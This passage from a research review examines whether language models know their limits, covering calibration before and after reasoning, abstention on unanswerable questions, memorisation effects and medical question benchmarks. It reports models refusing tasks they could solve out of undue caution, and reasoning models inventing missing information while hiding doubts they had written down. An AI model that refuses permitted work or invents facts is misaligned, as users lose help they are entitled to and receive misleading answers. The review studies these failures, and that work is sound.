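Even a high MIRAGE score does not prove that memorisation inflated the first verdict, because Kale and Nadadur did not grade the models' solutions to the changed tasks or have the models solve the originals. A refusal could therefore have several causes.

| Could the model solve the original? | Could it solve the changed task? | What the refusal would mean |
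|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Undue caution; the first verdict was right |
| Yes | No | A correct refusal, and possibly a memorised original |
| No | No | A correct refusal; the first verdict was overconfident, for whatever reason |

Only the second row fits the medical student story, and the experiment cannot distinguish it from the other rows. Kale and Nadadur also did not check whether the models had memorised the original tasks, which the models themselves had written for the experiment.

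The experiment also lacks a control in which the model judges the unchanged task again. The two verdicts came from differently worded prompts. The confirmation prompt called the task "simple" and asked for a single word, while the later prompt told the model to consider its boundaries and give either a solution or an explanation. Some models might have refused many of the original tasks under the later prompt.

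*Line of Duty* gives a rough baseline for how often a model refuses an unchanged task that it earlier called feasible. It used equal numbers of feasible and infeasible tasks, so this share is 1 − (2A − F), where A is accuracy and F is foresight. On the functional ceiling tasks, which were also at the edge of the models' abilities, the baseline is 18% for GPT-4o, 46% for Mistral Large and 57% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o's 79% in the later experiment is far above its baseline, so the changes to the tasks probably affected its verdicts. Mistral's 58% is not much higher than its baseline, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 46% is lower than its predecessor's. The comparison is imperfect because the tasks differed and the earlier ones had not been confirmed a second time.

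Finally, the changes may have spoiled some tasks. If four probabilities add up to 1 and a program raises each by 15%, they add up to 1.15, and the correct response is to point out the error. Tighidet and colleagues wrote rules to prevent such errors in MemoReason. Kale and Nadadur checked 10% of their changed tasks by hand.

### Memory as a source of mistakes

Riddles provide better evidence that memory can mislead a model about what a question requires. In a well-known one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The answer is that Friday is the name of his horse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed 30 such riddles to remove the trick. In their version the cowboy leaves on Monday, which can be explained just by counting the days.

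Without extended reasoning, nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, got 84.9% of the genuine riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. About nine in ten of their errors on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick. Human participants got 50.5% of the genuine riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones right.

Unlike Kale and Nadadur, Fascendini and colleagues tested for memorisation directly. They gave each model the first 40% of a genuine riddle and had it continue the text word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. But the models never rated their confidence, so we don't know whether they had some sign that the altered riddles were harder for them.

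Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, showed a model a question and an edited version of it, and asked whether the edit would change its answer. To check the prediction, they had the same model answer both versions several times and compared the most common answers. In one school maths problem, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both answered 623. After the researchers inserted a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 switched to 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini in all ten. Both had predicted that their answer would stay the same.

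Zeng and colleagues measure how far a model's predictions beat a simple rule that uses the model's overall habits but ignores the particular question, such as always predicting no change. They found limited skill across 18 models and several kinds of prediction. Some smaller models showed more skill than several of the strongest ones at predicting whether an edit would change the answer.

This is close to the test missing from *Mirage of Mastery*, because it compares a model's judgement of a change with what the model does. However, the edits were not designed to separate memorised from understood answers, and a model might predict correctly from general knowledge of how language models behave, without any information about how it reached its own answer.

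### Confident misconceptions

A model may also have learned something false. Fang and Tang (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge in Large Language Models*, distinguish this from never having learned the fact by checking both whether the model's answers are correct and whether they are consistent. They asked each question seven times, taking the model's most likely answer once and sampling with some randomness the other six times. The examples below use the question of which planet is the largest in the solar system.

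| Category | Most likely answer | Six random answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Highly known | Jupiter | Jupiter every time |
| 2. Maybe known | Jupiter | Not always Jupiter |
| 3. Weakly known | Saturn | Jupiter at least once |
| 4. Unconfident unknown | Saturn | Various wrong answers |
| 5. "May confident" unknown | Saturn | Wrong, with Saturn repeated |
| 6. Confident unknown | Saturn | Saturn every time |

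The category score is Σᵢ (7 − i)rᵢ, where rᵢ is the share of questions in category i. A question adds 3 points if the model's wrong answers vary, but only 1 if it gives the same wrong answer every time. Such a misconception scores lowest because checking whether the answers are consistent can't detect it.

Fang and Tang tested seven models from 2024 or earlier on 3,000 factual questions, and found that the models were confidently wrong, giving the same wrong answer every time, on between 6% and 13% of them. They conclude that stronger models are more assertive whether or not they are right. However, confident errors rose unevenly with model strength, and confident correct answers rose much faster. The weakest model, Qwen2-0.5B, was confidently wrong on 7% of the questions and confidently right on 6%, while the strongest, GPT-3.5, was confidently wrong on 12% and confidently right on 25%.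 GPT-3.5's confident answers were therefore wrong about a third of the time, compared with about half for Qwen2-0.5B.

Supplying the relevant information in the prompt made the models more consistent, but confident errors remained common. This fits the idea that a misconception is harder to correct than a gap in knowledge. However, some of these apparent misconceptions may be grading errors, because Fang and Tang accepted only answers that exactly matched the reference. A model that always gave a correct answer in different words could end up in the sixth category.

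Tests of whether a model understands an answer usually check that the answer stays the same when the question is reworded. A misconception also passes this test if the model applies it consistently. For example, a model that has wrongly learned that matrolene speeds up an enzyme will give the wrong answer about every medicine that the enzyme clears, however the user phrases the question.

Current models can make this kind of mistake when a document gives a familiar word a special meaning. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Terra and a DeepSeek model on such documents, with and without the definitions. The two GPT models rarely had trouble applying definitions they were given. Without the definitions, models tended to repeat the same errors, so asking again would not reliably expose the problem. When an automatic search selected passages from real contracts,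 it included the relevant definition only 29–44% of the time.

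## Does a model know whether it can reason its way to an answer?

To judge in advance whether it can solve a maths problem, a model has to predict how its reasoning will go, including whether it will choose the wrong method or make a mistake in a late step. Once it has written out a solution, it can check its steps for mistakes instead.

According to Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) in *CALIBER*, a model's confidence before reasoning should equal P(c = 1 | x), where x is the question and c is 1 if the answer turns out to be correct. After reasoning, it should equal P(c = 1 | x, z, ŷ), which also takes account of the written reasoning z and the answer ŷ.

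Suppose a model solves a problem in six of ten attempts. Before answering, the best confidence it can give is 60% every time, because nothing yet separates the attempts that will succeed from those that will fail. After answering, it could ideally give 100% to the six correct attempts and 0% to the four wrong ones. These ideal confidences would have Brier scores of 0.24 before answering and 0 afterwards. Poor discrimination before reasoning may therefore mean that the model's attempts are unpredictable rather than that it lacks self-knowledge.

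### Confidence before and after solving a problem

*Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 750 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 500 maths problems from Mathematics Stack Exchange and 400 logic puzzles. Each model first estimated its chance of solving a question, with instructions not to start solving it. It then answered in a separate prompt, reasoning in writing. Finally, it saw its answer and estimated the chance that it was correct.

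| Model and questions | Calibration error before | Calibration error after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, maths | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Sonnet 4.6, maths | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.70 |

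Both models had their lowest calibration error on trivia, but trivia was also where GPT-5.4 was worst at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. This is possible because a model's confidence can be close to its overall accuracy without being higher on right answers than on wrong ones.

Writing out a solution made the biggest difference to Sonnet in maths. Its forecasts were no better than chance, but its ratings of finished solutions had an AUROC of 0.79. This was the only change in AUROC clearly larger than the measurement uncertainty. Calibration error changed clearly only on the logic puzzles, where GPT-5.4 became better calibrated after reasoning and Sonnet became worse. Kale takes Sonnet's result as a sign that long reasoning can create false certainty.

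Kale limited every output to 450 tokens, or about 350 words, which is short for a difficult problem and may have distorted the maths and logic results. The confidence prompts did not mention the limit, so a model that could have solved a problem in 1,000 tokens would look overconfident if it predicted success. When it rated its confidence after answering, it may have been rating an unfinished solution.

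Two annotators also sorted 200 wrong answers by type of error. The models were most confident in answers with made-up facts or misused theorems (84% before answering and 76% after), and least confident in answers with sound facts but faulty reasoning. This suggests that the models had some sign that their reasoning might fail, but less of one that they were inventing things. However, the annotators' definitions depended partly on how sure an answer sounded, with confident inventions counted as one type and hedged answers as another. The change in a model's confidence between the two ratings did not distinguish the types of error.

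A reliable forecast would be more useful than a later check, because it could help users decide whether to look something up or use a stronger model before the model generates a full solution. Kale concludes that forecasts are generally too poorly calibrated for this, although they may be good enough on trivia, because answering first improved calibration so little there.

### Translated questions and local questions

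Kale repeated the experiment in Marathi, a language of western India, to see whether a model's self-assessment depends on the language or on the knowledge a question requires. Google Translate produced Marathi versions of all three question sets, and native speakers checked samples. Three native speakers also used Marathi news reports to write 201 new questions, such as which city the politician Bacchu Kadu was touring in 2023. The table shows calibration errors on questions that mainly test recall.

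| Questions | GPT-5.4 before | GPT-5.4 after | Sonnet 4.6 before | Sonnet 4.6 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia in English | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.071 | 0.077 |
| The same trivia in Marathi | 0.205 | 0.189 | 0.122 | 0.122 |
| Local questions in Marathi | 0.421 | 0.287 | 0.378 | 0.255 |

Translation made little difference, including on maths and logic, where no calibration error changed by more than 0.04. Both models were much worse calibrated on the local questions, and their forecasts had AUROCs of only 0.52 and 0.56. GPT-5.4's AUROC had little room to fall, because it was already close to chance on English trivia, at 0.57.

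The most likely explanation is that the models knew fewer of the answers and did not lower their confidence enough. If accuracy falls by 20 points and an overconfident model keeps giving the same ratings, its calibration error rises by 20 points. But the local questions also differed from the trivia in who wrote them, what they covered and how people graded them, and Kale accepts that the gap cannot be attributed to locality alone. Both models were noticeably better calibrated after answering the local questions than before, which was not the case on trivia. Seeing its own answer can therefore help a model even with recall, when the subject is obscure.

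### Are reasoning models better calibrated?

Reasoning models are language models trained to write long reasoning before they answer. This training usually uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. A model that works more carefully might also judge its work more accurately, but the evidence is mixed.

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and a Gemini 2.0 model, all now nearly two years old. The models were mostly overconfident, often stating more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. The researchers also varied how long two of the models reasoned. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, more reasoning raised accuracy by 10.8% and cut calibration error by 5.5%. On the short factual questions of SimpleQA, accuracy barely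 rose and calibration error went up.

In the same experiment, extra reasoning made the models more confident on questions they got wrong however long they reasoned. A model's calibration error on these questions equals its average confidence, since all its answers were wrong. From the lowest to the highest reasoning setting, this error rose by seven percentage points for o3-mini and by two for Claude.

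Mei and colleagues then gave the written reasoning to a fresh copy of the same model and had it rate the original answer. When the prompt asked for flaws in the reasoning, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 became better calibrated, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident. A neutral prompt tended to increase overconfidence. Whether rereading a solution improves self-assessment therefore depends on the model and the prompt.

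Finlay and colleagues trained two models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, on maths problems. When they rewarded only correct answers, as is standard, accuracy rose from 76% to 79% for the smaller model and from 75% to 83% for the larger one. But the models' post-answer confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right, with its AUROC falling from 0.64 to 0.50 for the smaller model and from 0.61 to 0.53 for the larger one. The AUROC also fell in five of six comparisons on other kinds of question.

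CALIBER adds two rewards to prevent this. The reward for the model's pre-answer confidence p is 1 − (p − s)², where s is the share of its attempts at the question that are correct. The reward for its post-answer confidence q is 1 − (q − c)², where c is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if not. With these rewards, the AUROC on maths rose to about 0.80 for both models and calibration error fell below 0.03, but accuracy was one or two percentage points lower than with the standard training.

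Finlay and colleagues also swapped the two targets to check that each rating needs its own. The 7-billion-parameter model did about as well as before on the maths problems, but both models were worse calibrated on three other sets of questions.

These scores cover only the post-answer ratings, so they don't show how well the models learned to forecast. A comparison method that trained models to rate their confidence only before reasoning had less success. Its calibration errors on maths were low (0.07 and 0.02), but its AUROCs were 0.68 for the smaller model and 0.51 for the larger one. The larger model's forecasts matched its overall accuracy but hardly distinguished the problems it would solve from those it wouldn't.

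The disagreement about reasoning models is partly about two separate things, written reasoning and training. Written reasoning can improve calibration, at least when it also makes the answers more accurate. Training that rewards only correct answers doesn't reward a model for reporting its confidence accurately, and it made discrimination worse in these two models. Both effects can occur in the same reasoning model, so its calibration depends on how its developers trained it.

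### Tasks that combine two skills

Many problems need several skills at once, and a model that can judge its ability in each skill may still misjudge its ability to combine them. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) gave 16 models 112 tasks, each combining two of eight skills, which included arithmetic, logic and spatial reasoning. Each model rated, from 0 to 100, its confidence that it would answer correctly. Every model had an average confidence above 73% and an accuracy below 54%.

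One possible reason models are overconfident on tasks that need two skills is that they don't account for the extra ways to fail. But a model that overrates itself on everything would also be overconfident on these tasks, so Wang subtracts the error in a model's confidence on one of the skills alone from the error in its confidence on the combined task. The difference was positive for all 16 models, between 0.43 and 0.76.

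This score may overstate the problem. It compares confidence with accuracy on each task, and if a model answers a task only once, its accuracy is either 0 or 1. A 50% rating is then always off by 0.5, even if it is perfectly calibrated. Subtracting the single-skill error won't remove this gap unless that error is calculated in the same way. The plain averages are better evidence that the models overrated themselves.

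Wang also gave 11 models tasks that required a skill without naming it. A model with good self-knowledge should be less confident when a task depends on a skill it lacks. The average correlation between a model's accuracy at the hidden skill and its confidence on the task was only 0.02 to 0.18 across models.

### Using what is known about a weakness

The last part of MIRROR tests whether models take their weaknesses into account when they decide what to do. Each task has two parts that need different skills, and a model can attempt a part, use a tool or pass it on. A skill counts as weak for a model if the model's accuracy at it is below its own median. The main score, the confident failure rate, is the share of weak-skill parts that the model attempts on its own and gets wrong.

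| Condition | Confident failure rate |
|---|---|
| The model gets no information about its skills | 0.600 |
| The model sees its own scores for each skill | 0.605 |
| It also gets instructions on how to act on them | 0.514 |
| An outside program uses the scores to decide | 0.143 |

The large drop in the last row partly follows from the definition, because a part that the program takes away from the model cannot count as a failure. In a related comparison, Wang handed off every weak-skill part, and the rate fell to zero regardless of who solved them. The size of the drop also depends on the analysis. The usual definition of a weak skill gave a drop of 53% in a check of alternative definitions, compared with 76% in the main result.

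The share of tasks that end in a correct answer is a fairer measure. This share rises from 37% to 48% if the helper gets half of the passed-on parts right, and it rises further with a better helper. The improvement is real but much smaller than the fall in confident failures. A drawback is that the model would have handled 39% of the passed-on tasks correctly itself.

The second row of the table is more informative about self-knowledge. There, the prompt listed the models' weaknesses, so the models did not need to detect them, but they still failed just as often. Instructions helped somewhat. This fits the separation between monitoring and control that Cao and colleagues found with confidence ratings. However, most of the 16 models are older open ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only leading commercial model.

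### Noticing a flaw and answering anyway

Sometimes a model cannot reason its way to an answer because the question is unanswerable. For example, a user might say that a vet prescribed their dog 5 mg/kg of prednisone and ask how much to give, without mentioning the dog's weight. A model that works through the problem should discover that the weight is missing.

*AbstentionBench*, which draws on 20 sets of questions like this, found that reasoning training made models worse at abstaining. It compares two reasoning models, a version of DeepSeek R1 and s1.1, with the ordinary chat models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less often on average, and they did worse even on maths and science. They often made up the missing information. When s1.1 could reason for longer, it solved more of the answerable problems, but it abstained no more often on one set of unanswerable maths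 problems and less often on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

The Tülu 3 models help to locate the cause, because their developers released a version after each stage of training. On most kinds of question, abstention improved during the earlier stages, when the model learned from example answers and human preferences. It got worse after the final stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check.

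The models in *AbstentionBench* date from 2025 or earlier, but *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in six families of small and medium-sized models. The ordinary versions were better at abstaining than at answering, while the reasoning versions were worse at abstaining. The reasoning versions also wrote at least as much on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. In an experiment, 83 people identified unanswerable questions at a rate well above chance and took about as long over them as over answerable ones.

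The models often seem to notice the problem. In *AbstentionBench*, their written reasoning contained doubts that were absent from their final answers. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that models usually first mentioned missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning. Such a mention is weak evidence that a model had reached a conclusion, because the prompt had warned that information might be missing and a model might mention the possibility routinely.

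In *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026) directly measured the difference between detecting a flaw in a question and acting on it. They collected flawed science questions from students and used each one in three prompts. The first only asked for an answer, the second also asked the model to point out anything that prevented one, and the third asked whether the question had a problem. The table shows how often each model identified the flaw.

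| Model | Asked to answer | Asked to answer, with a hint | Asked whether there is a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.9% | 48.6% | 88.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10.8% | 40.1% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.0% | 24.5% | 90.8% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10.2% | 27.8% | 75.2% |

In one question, a collection of card decks contains 543 club cards, and Jake takes 561 of them and returns 111. When asked how many remain, GPT-4 calculated 543 − 561 + 111 and answered 93. But it also replied, when asked whether the question had a problem, that Jake could not hold more club cards than there were. Ahn and colleagues read 646 such pairs of GPT-4's replies. In about 35%, GPT-4 had done the arithmetic without checking whether the situation was possible, and in about 25% it had answered a part of the question that made sense and ignored the rest.

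The last column of the table probably overstates the models' knowledge, because all 1,000 test questions are flawed and a model that tends to find problems in any question would score well. The models are also old, but the club card example still shows that a model can have the knowledge to reject a question and not use it when the prompt only asks for an answer.

### Training models to abstain

If rewarding only correct answers discourages abstention, different rewards should be able to restore it. Tsvilodub and colleagues tried to stop models from continuing to reason after noting that information was missing. Their reward is 0.5 + 0.5a − 0.5(n − k)/n, where a is 1 if the model correctly answers or abstains, n is the number of sentences in its reasoning, and k is the position of the first sentence that notes missing information. The reward therefore falls with each sentence the model writes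 after sentence k.

In four small models, this method raised abstention on unanswerable questions by about 15 to 18 percentage points and made the reasoning 44% shorter on average. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by three points, while a simple length penalty reduced it by nine. But a reward for correct answers and correct abstentions, with no length term, also improved abstention. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, so the choice of questions may explain much of the gain.

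In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) show how much the choice of questions matters. They trained a three-billion-parameter model on questions, about 30% of which were unanswerable. For an unanswerable question, the model received a reward of 0.3 for replying "I don't know" and another 0.7 if it correctly identified what was missing. For an answerable question, it received 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know".

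| Version of the model | Unanswerable: declined | Answerable: correct | Answerable: declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.4% | 48.8% | 18.8% |
| Full training | 68.1% | 57.2% | 20.4% |
| No unanswerable questions in training | 4.4% | 67.5% | 0.5% |
| No penalty for declining answerable questions | 82.4% | 46.1% | 36.2% |

After the full training, the model declined more unanswerable questions than the far larger DeepSeek-R1 (52.2%), and it correctly explained what was missing in 55.1% of all unanswerable questions. When trained without unanswerable questions, it solved more problems but almost never declined any. The model had some of this ability before any training, since putting five worked examples in the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, raised its refusals of unanswerable questions from 9.4% to 59.2%.

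The rewards do not encourage the model to recognise its own limits. On an answerable question, the model loses nothing for a wrong guess but loses a point for "I don't know", so guessing is the better choice even when it has almost no chance of being right. Liang and colleagues trained their model to recognise questions that nobody could answer from the information given. Some of the 20.4% of answerable questions it declined may have been too hard for it, but the benchmark counts them all as mistakes.

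### A flawed question or the model's own limits?

If a model can't answer because a question is missing information, it should ask for that information. If the problem is too hard, it should use a tool or pass the problem on. Ren and colleagues had models label questions as either flawed or beyond the model's ability, and found that models mistook each kind for the other. One problem compared how much chocolate two workers make without giving either amount. Models introduced symbols for the unknown amounts, failed to work them out and labelled the problem as beyond their ability. Another question asked which joke someone had removed from Wikipedia's page on dragons on a leap day before 2008. It has a definite answer, but models that couldn't give it called the question vague.

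The effect of reasoning on these labels depended on the kind of question. The table shows how well five sizes of the Qwen3 model recognised their own limits, on a scale from 0 to 100. The knowledge questions require the model to recall and combine several facts, and the maths problems are at international olympiad level.

| Qwen3 model | Knowledge, no extended reasoning | Knowledge, extended reasoning | Maths, no extended reasoning | Maths, extended reasoning |
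|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 19.7 | 19.3 | 36.6 | 12.7 |
| 4B | 7.6 | 19.0 | 23.3 | 10.9 |
| 8B | 4.0 | 35.6 | 24.5 | 18.7 |
| 32B | 55.2 | 65.0 | 52.2 | 35.0 |
| 235B | 53.2 | 40.5 | 84.8 | 0.0 |

Extended reasoning helped three of the five models recognise gaps in their knowledge, but in maths it made all five worse at recognising their limits. Ren and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason learn to treat every problem as solvable, so when they can't solve one, they attribute the failure to the question.

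Some of the fall in maths could be because the remaining failures were harder to notice. The score covers only the problems that a model failed to solve, and the 8B and 32B models solved many more problems with extended reasoning. This cannot explain the result for the largest model, whose accuracy was nearly the same with extended reasoning (80.0%) as without it (78.9%). For the largest and 4B models, the comparison is between separately trained versions, so the difference in training may matter as much as the reasoning.

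Ren and colleagues also trained two of the smaller models to use the labels. The training set contained 5,000 maths problems, of which some were ordinary, some had a condition missing, and some had been made extremely difficult. A model scored 1 for a correct answer or the correct label, −1 for a mistake, and 0 for labelling an ordinary problem as beyond its ability. For ordinary problems, this matches the scoring on AA-Omniscience, so a model scores higher on average by using the "beyond its ability" label when its chance of solving the problem is below one half. Liang and colleagues' rewards have no such threshold.

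With extended reasoning on, training raised the 8B model's score for recognising its own limits in maths from 18.7 to 60.8, while its accuracy stayed at about 78%. The 4B model's score rose from 23.3 to 53.5 without extended reasoning. Both models also got better at recognising their limits on knowledge questions, which the training had not included. When the researchers instead trained the 4B model only on answerable problems, its score for recognising its limits in maths fell to 13.3, and its score for recognising flawed questions fell from 68.6 to 21.4. However, the researchers had labelled the extremely difficult problems in advance as beyond the model, so the models may partly have learned to spot problems that would be too hard for most models of their size.

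## Which specialised domains show whether a model knows its limits?

The strongest models now get so few general-knowledge questions wrong that these questions are becoming a poor test of self-knowledge. Models still make plenty of errors in specialised domains, but some domains are more revealing than others. A domain is more useful when its questions have fixed answers, so that graders can agree on what is wrong, and when the model makes enough mistakes for scores like AUROC to be stable. It also helps to have an independent reason to think the model lacks some of the facts, for example because few texts mention them. The same material should yield both recall and reasoning questions, because comparing trivia with maths problems confuses the effect of an answer's level with the effect of its subject.

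Drug leaflets come close to having all four properties. A leaflet states the dose and the ingredients, many drugs rarely appear in other texts, and two leaflets together can show whether a combination is safe, as with Zelvorin and Pendaxil. A model is even less likely to know about events after its training, but it can recognise questions about them from their dates.

### Comparing subject groups

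Cacioli's Metacognitive Profile Atlas gives the widest comparison of domains. The table shows the average AUROC of its 33 models in each of six groups of MMLU subjects.

| Subject group | Average AUROC | Best group for | Worst group for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 0.750 | 15 models | 0 models |
| Factual recall | 0.703 | 7 | 5 |
| Social and moral | 0.697 | 4 | 9 |
| Humanities | 0.688 | 4 | 4 |
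| Natural science | 0.662 | 1 | 8 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 | 2 | 7 |

The applied subjects' lead is fairly secure. They came first in all 500 random resamplings of the questions, and their advantage over every group except factual recall was statistically significant. Natural science and formal reasoning each ranked in the bottom two in more than 90% of the resamplings. Models answered 83% of the applied questions correctly on average, compared with 92% in the humanities, so the applied questions were not easier.

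Cacioli suggests that questions in applied subjects such as law, medicine and accounting often depend on a specific fact, and that a model may have a clearer sign of whether it can retrieve a fact than of whether a chain of plausible steps has gone wrong. This fits the idea that self-knowledge is better for memorised answers than for reasoned ones. However, law and medicine exams also require students to apply rules to cases, and the Atlas does not sort its questions by level. The prompt also limited models to a letter and a confidence rating, so many had no written solution to check. In Kale's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings in maths became much more informative once it had written a solution, so the Atlas may underestimate how well models can judge their formal reasoning.

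The results for single models are much weaker, and many are based on few errors. When Cacioli randomly split the questions in two, the median correlation between a model's patterns of strong and weak groups in the two halves was only 0.16. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.889 on applied subjects and 0.485 on natural science. Sampling noise alone can't explain a gap that large, but the model had completed only 981 of the 1,500 questions.

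The subject groups may not mean much. If natural science were a meaningful group, models with informative confidence in one science subject would tend to have it in the others. But results for two subjects in the same group had an average correlation of 0.17, the same as for subjects in different groups. When Cacioli ranked individual subjects, the applied ones did not rank significantly higher than those in science and formal reasoning. The Atlas gives good reason not to use one confidence threshold for every subject, but it doesn't reliably show which threshold a particular model needs in a particular subject.

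We also can't learn much from it about law alone, because it averages law with medicine and accounting. Law would suit a test of self-knowledge, since a student can either recall a statutory deadline or apply it to a case. Chemistry would too, because a compound's properties can be the answer to one question and a step towards the answer to another. SciKnowEval includes chemistry at several levels, but it measures accuracy, not confidence.

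The Atlas and *Mirage of Mastery* both give some reason to distrust models' self-assessment in science, but they seem to disagree about medicine. Medicine belongs to the Atlas's best group, whereas Kale and Nadadur concluded in *Mirage of Mastery* that memorisation inflates self-assessment most in science and medicine, although only their science scores clearly stand out. The Atlas measures whether confidence is lower on wrong exam answers, while the MIRAGE score counts how often a model refuses altered versions of tasks it had called feasible, so a model could do well on the first measure and badly on the second. The boundaries between subjects are also uncertain. Cacioli left out MMLU's college medicine questions because they could count as either science or applied knowledge. To settle the disagreement about medicine, researchers would have to give models original and altered versions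 of the same medical questions, collect confidence ratings for both, and grade the answers.

### Drug leaflets

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Believe in What Medical AI Says?*, built ChiDrug, six sets of questions in Chinese, from the official leaflets of about 8,000 drugs. The language model Spark wrote most of the questions, three other models checked them, and licensed doctors reviewed the sets. This left 5,243 of roughly 7,100 questions. Four sets test recall of what a leaflet states. The other two, which the team classes as reasoning, involve choosing a suitable medicine for a described patient and identifying the risk of combining two drugs.

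| Question set | Questions | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | XiaoYi | HuatuoGPT2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall: dosage | 651 | 66% | 55% | 81% | 56% |
| Recall: what the drug treats | 705 | 74% | 75% | 78% | 47% |
| Recall: who should avoid it | 659 | 69% | 70% | 67% | 19% |
| Recall: how it works | 773 | 92% | 90% | 93% | 77% |
| Reasoning: choosing a medicine | 838 | 60% | 54% | 65% | 25% |
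| Reasoning: drug interactions | 1,617 | 60% | 61% | 63% | 26% |

The table shows four of the 13 models. XiaoYi, a medical model, had the highest average, but it comes from iFlytek, the company behind Spark and the research team.

Most models did worse on the reasoning sets, but recall varied just as much. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 90% of the questions about how drugs work but only 55% of those about dosage. A likely reason is that textbooks explain how azithromycin stops bacteria from growing, while the recommended dose can depend on the product and the infection. HuatuoGPT2 scored 26% on interactions, below the 33% expected from picking one of the three risk levels at random.

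A model may also answer the interaction questions without reasoning. Wu and colleagues started with a drug whose leaflet warns about an ingredient, then looked for another drug containing it. In their example, the leaflet for pitavastatin, a cholesterol drug, names azithromycin directly, so a model that had memorised the leaflet could recall the answer without combining any information.

The team tried seven methods on HuatuoGPT2, an open medical model, to find out whether a model could detect gaps in its own knowledge. The table shows averages over the six sets.

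| Method | What it uses | Precision when answering | Abstention accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No method | Answers everything | 41.6% | 41.6% |
| Post-calibration | The model's stated certainty | 41.4% | 42.1% |
| "I don't know" option | The model's choice | 41.2% | 41.8% |
| LNS | Token probabilities | 42.7% | 40.9% |
| Probing | The model's internal activity | 50.2% | 42.3% |
| R-tuning | Training to admit ignorance | 43.5% | 45.3% |
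| Self-consistency | Agreement among repeated answers | 48.4% | 39.1% |
| Semantic entropy | Variation in meaning among repeated answers | 52.9% | 45.8% |

Asking the model how certain it was or offering it an "I don't know" option made almost no difference, which Wu and colleagues attribute to its weak ability to follow instructions. Precision rose most when the researchers looked at its repeated answers or its internal activity. But they don't report coverage, so the model may have become more precise by declining most questions.

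The abstention scores are hard to reconcile with their definition. On the questions about who should avoid a drug, HuatuoGPT2 was right 18.7% of the time, and semantic entropy raised its precision to 28.1%. If its answers stayed the same, it must have declined at least a third of the questions, which would put its abstention accuracy at 52% or higher, but the reported figure is 27%. Repeated sampling may have changed some answers, but probably not enough to explain such a large gap.

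Self-consistency raised precision from 47% to 68% on what drugs treat, but lowered it from 19% to 15% on who should avoid them and from 26% to 21% on interactions, possibly because the model repeated the same wrong answers on the sets it knew least about. Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering*, found this limitation in seven open models. Disagreement among a model's answers exposed arbitrary errors but missed confident errors that the model repeated each time, like the misconceptions Fang and Tang found.

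### Single medical facts

Even the simplest questions in ChiDrug require a choice among several options. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a simpler task in *Fact or Guesswork?*, where models judged whether a single medical statement was true. They took facts from a large medical database and made three false versions of each by replacing one item with another of the same type. GPT-4o mini accepted, for example, that a multivitamin tablet contained Lipitor, a cholesterol drug.

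A model that rejected every statement would be right 75% of the time. The GPT models averaged 83% and the Claude 3 models 77%, while all four families of general-purpose open models scored below this baseline, at 59% to 71%. Most models were better at rejecting false statements than at accepting true ones. The GPT models accepted 69% of the true statements and rejected 88% of the false ones. Li and colleagues suggest that the tendency to reject comes from uncertainty, but a habit of replying "false" would produce the same pattern.

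All the models whose confidence was plotted against accuracy were poorly calibrated to some degree. MeLLaMA-13B, which had extra medical training, came closest to perfect calibration when its confidence was above 50%. Models also did worse on rare diseases, as one would expect if the facts were missing from memory. These are mostly small models from 2024 or earlier, so the accuracy figures are out of date, but the test isolates recall better than most medical exams do.

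### From medical facts to patient cases

In *Evaluating LLMs Across Multi-Cognitive Levels*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) arranged medical tasks into three levels: grasping basic knowledge, applying it, and solving problems in realistic scenarios. Accuracy fell at each higher level in six model families, and model size mattered more at the higher levels. A model that gets more questions wrong could lower its confidence to match, so these results don't show that self-knowledge also falls.

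Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Jev in Medicine*. They collected confidence ratings on exam questions from MetaMedQA and difficult diagnoses from DiagnosisArena, a collection of published patient cases. They tested GPT-6 Sol and Jev, a model that assigns probabilities to a fixed list of options and does not write text.

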